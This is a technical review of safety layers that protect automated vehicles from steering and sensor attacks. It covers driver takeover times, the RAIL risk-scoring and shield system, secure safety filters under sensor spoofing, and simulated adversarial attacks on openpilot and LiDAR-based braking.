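Drivers take far longer to respond than a steering attack allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. An analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, cited in the review, found study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

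With sideways acceleration capped at 3 metres per second squared, an attacker can move the car 11 metres sideways in 2.72 seconds. To keep the car in its lane, equally strong counter-steering has to start within 0.55 seconds, which is sooner than the fastest average driver response in the studies. An average is also a poor basis for a design, because some drivers respond much more slowly. Liang and colleagues add that drivers who get too little time tend to overreact, while those who get too much may think the takeover request is a false alarm.

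Experiments usually give drivers far more notice than they might get in an attack. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came when the car, travelling at 100 km/h, was seven seconds, or 194 metres, from a collision site. A driver whose steering has just been corrupted may get no notice. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) mentions an experiment in which automation switched off without warning and 75 percent of participants could not prevent a lane departure.

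Recordings from real roads show a similar delay in braking. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds. Drivers often step in because a gap is shrinking, so the handover did not necessarily cause the fall. But in the larger set of 6,206 takeovers, the driver had begun to act before the assistance disengaged in 65.6 percent of those with braking or steering, a head start that someone surprised by an attack would not have.

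The safety layer therefore has to steady the car before a handover can complete the containment, and it has to keep driving until the driver responds. UNECE's amended text of UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to keep operating during a takeover request and to escalate its warning within four seconds. Normally the system may switch off only if the driver is holding the steering wheel. After that, the car may reduce its steering support gradually to ease the driver in. For a severe failure, manufacturers may use a different procedure, which they have to declare and have assessed.

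### How RAIL scores risk

Wasif and colleagues simulated a system called RAIL (Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop with Adaptive Intrusion Response), which combines detection, several of these responses and human override in one loop. Ten times a second, it converts three warning signs, or cues, into values between 0 and 1.

The curvature cue compares how sharply the planned route bends with how sharply the car is actually turning, which the system calculates as the rate of turn divided by the speed. With *κ*ₚ for the planned curvature, *κ*ₑ for the executed one and *κ*ₘ for the largest feasible one, the cue is

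*r*₁ = *σ*(|*κ*ₚ − *κ*ₑ| / *κ*ₘ),

where *σ* is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A steady push on the steering should raise this cue.

The time-to-collision cue is

*r*₂ = exp(−*d* / (*τv*)),

where *d* is the distance along the car's path to the most threatening object, *v* the closing speed and *τ* a time scale that the designer sets. If *τ* is two seconds, an object two seconds away gives 0.37 and one half a second away gives 0.78.

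The LiDAR cue measures how unusual the 72 beam readings are compared with clean recordings. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in beams that normally vary little and accounts for which beams normally vary together. A second logistic function, with its own centre and scale, converts the distance to a value between 0 and 1. Spoofing or blinding the sensor should raise this value.

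RAIL combines the cues by a "noisy-OR" formula, which treats each weighted cue as the probability of an independent sign of danger and calculates the probability of at least one:

score = 1 − (1 − 0.3*r*₁)(1 − 0.4*r*₂)(1 − 0.3*r*₃).

The shields, RAIL's corrective responses, engage when the score exceeds 0.3. The next table works out the formula for several combinations.

| Curvature | Time to collision | LiDAR | Score | Exceeds 0.3 |
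|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | Yes |

Only the time-to-collision cue can exceed the threshold alone. A fully saturated curvature cue gives exactly 0.3, so an attacker who steers the car off an empty road while the LiDAR readings are normal would not trigger a shield unless another cue added a small contribution. With equal weights of one third, any single saturated cue would exceed the threshold, at 0.33.

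The printed curvature formula also doesn't match Wasif and colleagues' description, in which small errors give values near zero. The formula uses a standard logistic function, which gives 0.5 at zero, so a car that follows its route perfectly would have a curvature cue of 0.5 and a score of at least 0.15. Values near zero would require an offset that the formula lacks. The paper's results suggest that the program had one, because one version of RAIL with all three cues averaged a score of 0.12, below the 0.15 minimum.

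The offset greatly affects when a shield engages. Suppose *τ* is two seconds and the car is approaching an obstacle without any attack. The score passes 0.3 when the time to collision drops below 0.58 seconds if the other two cues are at zero, but below 5.1 seconds if both are at 0.5. Anyone reproducing the system would have to determine the offset before choosing a threshold.

Dividing by the largest feasible curvature also makes the cue too insensitive at speed. With the front wheels turned 0.35 radians and 2.7 metres between the axles, that curvature is about 0.13 per metre. A one-degree steering offset produces a curvature of 0.0065 per metre, or 5 percent of the maximum, so it barely moves the cue. Yet at 16 metres per second, that offset takes a car across the lane line in about a second. Dividing instead by the curvature that gives 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration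 at the current speed makes the same offset count as 55 percent.

Even a well-scaled curvature cue can't distinguish an attack from a swerve around a real obstacle, since both take the car off its planned route. During such a swerve, an automatic correction to the route would steer the car back towards the obstacle.

### Choosing and applying a shield

When the score passes the threshold, RAIL selects a shield, a function that makes the policy's command more cautious. Wasif and colleagues give a steering guard, a brake bias and a speed cap as examples. RAIL chooses among shields using a contextual bandit, a method that learns from the results of its choices.

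Each shield has three learned numbers, one per cue. RAIL multiplies them by the current cue values and adds the results to get the shield's preference score. It then picks a shield at random, with each shield's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. During training, a "temperature" parameter falls, which makes RAIL pick the highest-scoring shield more often.

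After each intervention, RAIL records a success if no human takes over within a set time, subtracts a small penalty if the policy's command was changed a lot, and uses the result to update the chosen shield's numbers. In a car without a driver, nobody could take over, so every intervention would count as a success, even one that led to a crash. Only the penalty would differ between shields, so RAIL would learn to favour whichever shield changed the command least.

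The car doesn't simply carry out the shield's command. With *a* for the policy's command, *s* for the shield's and *α* for the shield's authority between 0 and 1, the executed command is

*u* = (1 − *α*)*a* + *αs*.

RAIL smooths the risk score before deriving *α* from it and limits how much the command can change from one cycle to the next. Wasif and colleagues give no formula for turning the score into authority.

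A human can overrule the result at any time. RAIL stores each takeover with the risk score and the command that the car executed. It then replays takeovers and near misses more often in training, so the policy learns most from the situations that went wrong. The policy therefore learns from driving that the shields partly controlled. No published comparison tests such a policy with the whole safety layer removed, although Ferlez and colleagues found that a policy trained with a filter drove worse without it.

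### Why blending sets no hard bound

Any shield authority below 100 percent leaves the attacker with some control of the steering. Suppose the policy commands the full 0.35 radians, the shield commands zero, and the shield has 70 percent authority. The executed angle is 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.105 radians, about six degrees. At 100 km/h, this would require about 30 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, by the formula *V*²*δ*/*L*. Ordinary tyres deliver less than a third of that on a dry road, so the car would slide.

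The following figures come from the same calculation with other authorities and speeds. The lowest speed, 22.8 km/h, was RAIL's average in the simulator.

| Shield's authority | Remaining angle | At 22.8 km/h | At 58 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.245 rad | 3.6 m/s² | 23 m/s² | 70 m/s² |
| 70% | 0.105 rad | 1.6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 30 m/s² |
| 90% | 0.035 rad | 0.5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
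| 97% | 0.0105 rad | 0.2 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

At 22.8 km/h, giving the shield 70 percent authority keeps the remaining sideways acceleration within the limit of 3 metres per second squared that UN Regulation No. 79 sets for lane keeping. At 58 km/h, the same authority leaves more than three times the limit, and at 100 km/h the shield needs about 97 percent to meet it. Blending that works well in a slow simulation may therefore fail on a motorway. A shield that receives the policy's command could compensate by steering the other way, which RAIL's formula allows but does not require. At 70 percent authority, it would have to command −0.15 radians to bring the executed angle to zero.

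A hard limit applied after the blend keeps *u* within safe bounds for every policy command and every value of *α*. The safety layer calculates the smallest and largest safe steering angles for the current speed and lane position, and if *u* falls outside that range, moves it to the nearer of the two. The hard limit also has to come after the limit on how much the command can change between cycles. Otherwise, the rate limit could delay the correction while the wheels are still at the attacker's angle.

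Blending can also fail even when both commands are sensible. If a lorry blocks the road, the policy may steer left around it and the backup right, and an equal mixture sends the car straight into the lorry. Jäger and colleagues list such cancellation as one reason blended control is difficult to certify. They note that designers who want a proof for every situation may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary, which reduces performance. The advantage of blending is smoother commands.

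### RAIL's ablations

An ablation removes or simplifies one component of a system to see how much it contributes. Wasif and colleagues did this in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads and traffic. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. Safety violations are collisions or lane departures, counted per run, and the disturbance rate is the share of control cycles with uncomfortable acceleration.

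| Version | Success rate | Safety violations | Disturbance rate | Average risk score | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RAIL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 0.15 | 22.8 km/h |
| No curvature cue | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.0140 | 0.17 | 22.7 km/h |
| No time-to-collision cue | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.0220 | 0.12 | 22.5 km/h |
| No LiDAR cue | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.0049 | 0.15 | 23.3 km/h |
| Fixed shields | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.0180 | 0.16 | 19.7 km/h |
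| Equal weights | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.0056 | 0.16 | 20.4 km/h |
| No penalty for large corrections | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.0044 | 0.12 | 16.6 km/h |

Wasif and colleagues conclude that time to collision is the most important cue, and the success rates support this for ordinary driving. Fixed shields led to even more violations than dropping that cue, so choosing the right response seems to matter at least as much as any one cue. Without the penalty, RAIL shielded too much, and the car had slightly fewer violations but slowed down and reached its goal less often.

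The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the complete system's success rate varied by about 0.07 between training runs. The ablation results don't include such a margin, so a drop from 0.85 to 0.83 is almost no evidence that the ablated component helps.

In the ablations, complete RAIL has the same success, violation and disturbance figures as in the runs without attacks. Its success rate under attack was 0.68 with corrupted commands and 0.80 with false LiDAR data. The ablations therefore show which cues help in ordinary traffic, but not which matter under attack. The curvature and LiDAR cues exist mainly to detect attacks, so ordinary driving is a poor test of their value. It would be useful to repeat both attacks with each cue removed.

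Even without an attack, the complete RAIL system averaged 0.75 violations per run. It reduces risk compared with most of the systems Wasif and colleagues tested, but it does not keep the car within fixed bounds.

### Graded response or immediate switch

A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. A system that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 gives three or four false alarms an hour. Passengers may not notice if each one causes a slight correction for half a second, but the car would be unusable if each one caused a complete stop. After such a stop, Regulation No. 157 requires the driver to restart the engine before using automated lane keeping again.

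Designers can raise the threshold, but detection then takes longer. *OT-DETECT* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks by adding up evidence over time, proves a bound on the average delay that grows roughly in proportion to the threshold. Suppose an attack adds one unit of evidence every tenth of a second. An alarm set at three units goes off after 0.3 seconds, and one set at six goes off after 0.6. If a weaker attack adds a quarter of a unit each time, the delays become 1.2 and 2.4 seconds.

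Smoothing also adds delay. Suppose each new smoothed score is 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the latest reading. If the reading jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the smoothed score passes 0.3 after four checks, or 0.4 seconds. By then, an attacker accelerating the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared has moved it 0.24 metres and brought its sideways speed to 1.2 metres per second. Full counter-steering must begin within the next 0.15 seconds, so a blend that starts gently at this point is too weak.

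An immediate switch can cause chattering, which *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) defines as frequent jumps in a signal or operating mode. Chattering wears out actuators and makes the ride rough. Filters can chatter too, as small changes near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off. Wasif and colleagues intend the random choice of shield to prevent chattering. But if two shields have equal preference scores and RAIL picks again at random in every cycle, the choice will change about five times a second. The smoothing reduces the effect on the steering, but a rule that keeps one shield for a minimum time would be simpler.

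*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* combines the two approaches. Inside the safe set, the system mixes the performance command with the safe one. The share of the safe command rises towards the boundary and reaches 100% there, so the switch to using only the safe command is smooth. The guarantee comes from using only the safe command at the boundary, so the mixture needs no separate proof.

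After an incident, investigators need to work out why the car acted as it did. At every step, RAIL logs the active shield, its authority, the preference scores and the cue that contributed most, which is more detail than many switches record. But RAIL chooses the shield randomly, and the parameters behind that choice may have changed since the last trip, so investigators would also need the random draw and the parameters in force at the time. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for its version of the problem, at least one optimal switching rule is deterministic and uses only the current state. The finished product therefore doesn't need randomness, even if it helps during training.

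Switching also takes little computing time. On a delivery robot, the decision module of Jäger and colleagues took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. However, predicting a single step ahead was enough only while the vehicle behaved exactly like the model. In a more realistic simulator, they had to determine how much further ahead the module needed to predict. Nesti and colleagues likewise stress that designers have to work out the switching rule for each system.

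For a car that may be under attack, the evidence favours using graded responses for weak warnings and a switch for the safety guarantee:

1. A hard limit applies to every command, after any blending.
2. While the backup could still recover the car, a raised risk score leads to mild measures, such as a longer following gap or a lower speed. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h cuts the sideways acceleration from a given steering angle by 36 percent and costs little if the alarm was false.
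3. If the next command could take the car out of the recoverable set, the backup takes over at once, whatever the risk score.
4. If the car keeps turning differently from the commands it receives, and neither wind nor a slippery road explains it, the policy does not get control back. The backup brings the car to a stop, and a driver can take over once the car is steady.

The fourth step fails if the attack enters downstream of the safety layer, so the layer should check within a few cycles that the car is responding to the backup. If it isn't, the layer should use the separate braking path.

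## Keeping the safety layer working when its sensors are deceived

A correct safety filter that works from a false position will let dangerous commands through. For example, if a car is 0.2 metres from the left lane line and drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second, the filter, with the barrier function and settings from the section on limits, makes the car accelerate away from the line at 1 metre per second squared or more. If a sensor attack adds 0.7 metres to the measured distance, the filter calculates as though the line were 0.9 metres away and allows the policy its full 2.5 metres per second squared towards the line. If the policy accelerates that hard, the car crosses the line a quarter of a second later.

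False measurements can disable a safety filter, even in a system that monitors its sensors for anomalies. The safety layer therefore needs a margin that covers the false readings, enough sensors to expose them, or a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

### A margin for the worst error

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the safety margin must be to withstand an attacker who controls every sensor but wants to avoid an alarm. In its numerical example, ordinary disturbances can cause an estimation error of up to 1.22 units, while the attacker can cause up to 19.37, about 16 times as much. Under attack, the simulated system left its safe set with a margin of 1.22 but stayed inside with a margin of 19.37.

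The ratio would be different for a car, but the example shows how much space this remedy can take up. If ordinary errors in lane position were five centimetres, 16 times that would be 0.8 metres, which is all the room a 1.9-metre-wide car has on each side in a 3.5-metre lane.

A stricter alarm also limits the attacker. In many of the stable systems that Stafström and colleagues generated at random, they could lower the alarm threshold by a quarter without causing many more false alarms. But they also prove that the error can grow without limit in a system that doesn't settle by itself. A car's position in its lane doesn't settle by itself, so no fixed margin protects a car from an attacker who controls all its sensors.

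A margin is more practical if the attacker can make only small changes. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) protects a system in which a neural network estimates the position from camera images. It assumes the attacker can change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. At every step, a verification program calculates the range of positions the network could report for any image within that limit. The filter widens this range by the network's normal error and chooses a command that is safe for every position in it.

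In simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second along a runway with 10 metres on each side of the centreline. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway under attacks that could otherwise make it leave. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, which is fast enough for a car, but the images had only 8 by 16 pixels. A printed patch on the road could also change the pixels it covers by far more than the assumed limit, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

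### Choosing a command that is safe for every plausible position

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, put no limit on how false a reading can be. They limit only how many sensors the attacker can corrupt, and they don't assume that any particular sensor is trustworthy. Their filter works as follows:

1. It stores the latest readings from all sensors, along with the commands that the system carried out in that time.
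2. It goes through every group of sensors that is left after removing the permitted number of false ones. With three sensors and at most one false, these groups are the three possible pairs.
3. For each group, it looks for the past position and speed that best fit the readings. If even the best fit is worse than normal measurement noise can explain, the group must contain a false sensor, and the filter discards it.
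4. It uses a model of the vehicle and the stored commands to carry each remaining result forward to the present.
5. It surrounds each result with a margin for noise.
6. It chooses the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition for all the remaining positions and speeds.

The true position is always among those the filter considers, because at least one group contains only correct sensors.

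Suppose the car from the opening example measures its distance to the left line with a camera, with LiDAR, and with satellite positioning and a map. The true distance is 0.2 metres, and a correct reading is off by no more than 0.05 metres. The attacker has corrupted the camera data, so the camera reading is 0.90 metres, while the LiDAR reading is 0.22 and the satellite reading is 0.20. For simplicity, assume that the car knows its sideways speed and uses only one set of readings.

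| Pair of sensors | Best-fitting distance | Difference from each reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | 0.56 m | 0.34 m | Discarded |
| Camera and satellite | 0.55 m | 0.35 m | Discarded |
| LiDAR and satellite | 0.21 m | 0.01 m | Kept |

Only the LiDAR and satellite pair fits within the noise limit. The margin around its result is the noise limit plus the remaining difference, or 0.06 metres, so the car is between 0.15 and 0.27 metres from the line. The filter has to be safe for the whole range, including the most demanding case of 0.15 metres, so it makes the car accelerate away from the line at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. Without the margin, the minimum would be 1.0.

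A subtler attacker might change the camera reading to only 0.27 metres, which also fits the satellite reading. The filter would then keep more than one pair, but the correct pair would still be among them. A small change like this can make the filter more cautious, but it can't make the filter approve a command that is unsafe at the true position.

Falsifying two sensors would defeat the filter in this example. If the camera and satellite readings were both 0.90 metres, the filter would keep that pair and discard both pairs that include the LiDAR. The method therefore depends most on the designer's assumption about how many sensors are false. Two cameras that feed the same neural network should count as one sensor, because an attack on the network corrupts both. So should two sensors whose readings travel over a bus that the attacker can write to.

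### When no safe command exists

The number of sensors a car needs depends on how many may be false. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), which gives the theory behind the filter, considers whether the system's state can still be determined after some sensors are removed. Suppose at most *s* sensors are false. If the state can be determined after removing any 2*s* sensors, only the true state fits the data. If it can be determined after removing any *s* sensors, but not always after removing 2*s*, a limited number of false states may also fit. With less redundancy, infinitely many false states can fit.

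If each sensor can measure the lane position on its own, three sensors are enough to identify one false reading. With two, the car may have to allow for both measured positions, because either reading could be false. With only one, the car can't rule out any position, because that reading could be the false one.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extend the method to vehicles whose motion doesn't follow linear equations. They prove that, without noise, a safe command always exists if the barrier function is valid and the true state is the only one that fits the data. With less sensor redundancy, safety is guaranteed only as long as the filter can find a command that is safe for every state that fits the data.

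A safety layer sometimes can't keep working when its sensors are deceived. Suppose a car has two position sensors and one gives false readings. One sensor shows the car 0.2 metres from the left line and drifting left at 1 metre per second. The other shows it 0.2 metres from the right line and drifting right at the same speed. The two cases require full counter-steering in opposite directions, so no steering command is safe for both.

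Braking doesn't solve the problem either. A car travelling at 16 metres per second and drifting sideways at 1 metre per second is pointing about 3.6 degrees away from the lane. If it starts 0.2 metres from the line and brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, it travels 16 metres, moves 1 metre sideways and stops 0.8 metres over the line. The safety layer should therefore slow the car as soon as its sensor readings fit more than one plausible position, while some command is still safe for all of them.

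A safety filter can sometimes keep a vehicle within its limits even when the sensor data fit several possible positions. In the 2024 paper's example, a simulated vehicle moved on a flat surface with two sensors for each coordinate of its position and speed. Three of the eight sensors gave false readings, and four different states fitted the data. The filter kept all four inside the permitted area. In the nonlinear study, a vehicle had five sensors, two of which gave false readings, and had to stay within 3 metres of a centreline. A remote controller that received only the two false readings steered it out of this band, but the vehicle stayed inside when the filter was on board.

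Checking every group of sensors takes more computing time as the number of sensors grows. Three sensors with one false give three groups, while eleven with five false give 462. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster method that splits the state into parts and finds the plausible values of each part separately. A majority vote on each part could choose a false value if too many sensors are corrupted, so the method keeps every value with enough support. It then assumes the worst combination of these values, even if impossible, so the resulting command is safe but more cautious than necessary. A car with three to five independent ways of measuring its lane position wouldn't need this shortcut.

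### What the drone experiments tested

Tan and colleagues tested the secure safety filter on a quadrotor drone, first in simulation and then in flight. The drone followed a square path just inside a boundary, which was 6 metres from the centre in simulation and 3 metres in flight. The filter received two copies of the drone's horizontal position and speed, eight measurements in all, and the attack changed one measurement. Each test began without an attack, continued under attack with an ordinary safety filter, and ended under attack with the secure one.

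The tests used four kinds of false reading: a constant value, added noise, a scaled value and a shifted value. With the ordinary filter, the drone crossed the boundary under the constant and scaled readings in simulation, and also under the shifted reading in flight, where the shift was larger. With the secure filter, it returned to the permitted area in every case and continued on its route.

During the flight with the reading shifted by 1.5 metres, the drone also kept further away from one side of the boundary, probably because a constant shift is consistent with the drone's motion, so the filter can't identify the correct copy and has to satisfy both. A 1.9-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane has 1.6 metres of sideways room, so the same shift would leave it only 0.1 metres. A shift of more than 1.6 metres would leave no position that was inside the lane according to both copies. A third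 independent measurement would resolve the ambiguity.

These results come from a drone, which can hover, so the researchers had the filter order a speed of zero whenever it found no safe command. A car on a motorway has no equivalent fallback. The flight tests were also easier than a real attack in one respect, because the second set of measurements was an exact duplicate of the first. Two real sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, so the filter would need a wider margin for noise. The experiments show that the method runs in real time on a drone and copes with one false measurement out of eight, but nobody has yet shown the same for a car in traffic.

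### False camera data in openpilot

The evidence from driving concerns simpler defences. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) showed that a deceptive road surface could make the version of openpilot current at the time leave its lane in 0.9 seconds on average, well before a typical driver would react. In ten trials with a real vehicle, emergency braking failed to prevent a collision with dummy obstacles. comma.ai has since replaced openpilot's driving model, so these figures don't describe the current software.

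Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested a later version, openpilot 0.9.7, together with the protection that a car and its driver might provide. They used the MetaDrive simulator. In every run, the car travelled at 80 km/h towards a slower vehicle that was initially 60 or 230 metres ahead. In the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead

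- kept a constant speed,
- sped up,
- slowed down,
- braked suddenly to a stop,
- kept a constant speed while another car cut in, or
- changed lanes to reveal a second vehicle in front of it.

The experiments changed the neural network's output directly, by amounts taken from earlier studies of attacks with deceptive images, rather than showing it such images. One attack falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead, another the curvature of the path the car should follow, and a mixed attack did both. The results therefore show what happens after a deception succeeds, but not how often one would succeed.

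Chen and colleagues combined four protective measures. A simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. A command check imitated the acceleration limits of openpilot's separate safety board. Automatic emergency braking used either the compromised distance reading or an independent sensor. A learned backup controller, which received correct data, took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's.

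Without any of these measures, every attack ended in an accident, meaning that the car hit another vehicle or left its lane. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination of measures prevented. Each figure is based on about 120 runs.

| Active measures | False distance | False curvature | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command check | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
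| Emergency braking, compromised data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver, check and emergency braking, compromised data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, check and emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
| Learned backup | 32.50% | 40.00% | 23.08% |

The difference between 19.17 and 100 percent in the first column is the clearest result in the study. Both cases used the same braking rule and differed only in the source of the distance. If the safety layer uses the same false distance as the policy, it makes the same mistake.

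The 100 percent is partly due to early braking. Emergency braking began at 90 percent of full force when the time to collision, in seconds, fell below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8, which is 5.8 seconds at 80 km/h. With this threshold, the car would probably also brake hard in ordinary traffic, so a production car would need to brake later and might not prevent every collision.

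Under false curvature, the independent sensor made almost no difference to emergency braking because the attack left the distance data correct. Braking still prevented about 40 percent of the accidents by sometimes stopping the car before it left the lane. The best combination prevented 53.33 percent, but with around 120 runs, its difference of five percentage points from the driver alone could easily be due to chance. The learned backup was the only automatic measure with correct lane data, which a car needs to correct its steering before a human can react.

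The learned backup's results suggest that a simple controller designed to take over also needs to steer well. Under false distance data, the backup prevented nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead. But it steered poorly even though it had correct sensor data, and the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in 65.83 percent of runs.

### Reaction time and slippery roads

Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks with only the driver active and varied the reaction time.

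| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

Reaction time mattered most under false curvature, where the share of accidents prevented fell from 77.5 to 40 percent. Even with a driver who always responded within one second, faster than most people would, more than a fifth of these accidents still happened. The figures don't fall steadily, which is another sign that differences of a few points mean little.

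They also reduced the road's grip while keeping the driver, the command check and emergency braking that relied on compromised data all active. Halving the grip, roughly as heavy rain might, changed little. The measures prevented 47.50 percent of accidents when the attack falsified distance and 45.83 percent when it falsified curvature. With three quarters of the grip gone, as on ice, they prevented 43.33 and 18.33 percent. The loss of grip impaired steering corrections far more than braking, which fits the earlier calculation in which a filter that assumed a dry road started counter-steering too late on ice.

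### When safety measures get in each other's way

In mixed attacks, the driver prevented 69.17 percent of accidents when acting alone, but only 50 to 51.67 percent when the command check and emergency braking were also active. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to emergency braking having the highest priority in their simulation. It overrode the driver, although most accidents in mixed attacks were lane departures, which steering handles better than braking. With emergency braking on an independent sensor, the driver steered in only 12.5 percent of runs, compared with 32.5 percent when acting alone.

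The paper's table suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The driver and the command check without emergency braking prevented only 38.33 percent, so most of the loss appeared before emergency braking was added, and adding it recovered some of the loss. A gap of 31 points is too large to be chance if the runs were independent. The check may have interfered with the driver, or the simulation may have handled that combination differently. To find out, someone would have to repeat the runs and record which component controlled the brakes and steering at each moment.

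It is also odd that the driver did better against the mixed attack than against false curvature alone. The driver braked in 64 percent of the mixed runs but only 30 percent of the curvature runs, so the false distance probably created a danger that the driver noticed sooner. Braking then gave the driver more time to deal with the steering.

A fixed ranking of whole components is a poor way to combine them, whatever caused the loss. Emergency braking needs priority in controlling the brakes, but it doesn't need to take the steering away from a driver or backup controller that is correcting the car's course. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so a safety layer that recognises a steering attack should also brake a little less hard than it could. Designers also need to test their measures together, because a component that helps on its own may make the whole system worse.

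### Accidents without an attack

Chen and colleagues first ran each scenario 20 times with openpilot driving and without any attack. The car had an accident in 12 of the 120 runs. Ten of these happened in the scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly to a stop, especially on a bend, where openpilot approached too fast. The other two happened in the scenarios with the slowing vehicle and the car cutting in. In one scenario, the car came within 7 centimetres of a lane line.

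Some of the accidents under attack would have happened anyway, so even a defence that perfectly cancelled the attack would not reach a 100% prevention rate. The sudden-stop scenario makes up a sixth of the runs, so its results should be reported separately, alongside the accident rate without an attack.

All of this took place in simulation. The simulated driver followed fixed rules and always responded after the same delay, whereas a real driver might panic or not be watching. The command check was a software copy of the one on openpilot's board, and the simulator could not vary the light realistically. The study is good evidence about which weaknesses to look for, such as shared sensors and conflicting interventions, but much weaker evidence about how many accidents a particular car would avoid.

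### Objects that vanish, appear or flicker

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) examined emergency braking and cruise control in a car that relies on LiDAR. An attacker can mislead LiDAR detection by placing physical objects near a road, without access to the car. Like Chen and colleagues, the researchers simulated the effects by changing the list of detected objects. Emergency braking started when the time to collision fell below a fixed threshold of 1.2 seconds, far later than in the openpilot study.

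The most dangerous error was a real vehicle that disappeared from the list. When the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, the car collided with it in 27.3 percent of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car with a threshold of 1.2 seconds has 12 metres in which to brake and needs 8.3 metres if it slows at 6 metres per second squared. A delay of 0.6 seconds leaves only 6 metres, so the car hits the vehicle at a relative speed of about 5 metres per second even if the brakes respond instantly.

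False objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of motorway runs, and most of these objects lasted less than 0.3 seconds. No car hit anything in front of it, but the needless braking put traffic behind at risk. When real objects flickered in and out of the list, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4 percent of runs. When the car overestimated distance by 20 percent, it braked half a second late on motorways.

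Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards to the controllers. Unlike RAIL's LiDAR cue, these don't examine the sensor's raw readings.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Brake in an emergency only for an object detected in three consecutive frames | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Limit how quickly the braking command can change | No more alternating in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Slow down when detection becomes unstable | Collisions after a vehicle vanished fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of motorway runs; journeys took 6.8% longer |

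With all three active, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9 percent and false emergency stops by 54.1 percent.

Each safeguard has a drawback. If the LiDAR produces ten frames a second, waiting for three of them delays braking for a real obstacle by at least 0.2 seconds after the first detection. A car moving at 16 metres per second travels 3.2 metres in that time. An attacker can still trigger the brakes by keeping the false object in view for longer. Limiting how quickly braking can change also slows a genuine emergency stop. Slowing down is the safest of the three for a car that may be under attack, since it helps whether the missing vehicle is real or not, though an attacker could use it to hold up traffic.

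A controller could also remember a vehicle that has just vanished from its sensor data and keep braking for its predicted position. This would work for a gap of half a second, because a lorry can't leave the lane that quickly. After several seconds, the prediction becomes unreliable because the lorry may have turned off or stopped. Only another sensor, such as a radar with its own connection to the brakes, can then show whether the road ahead is clear.

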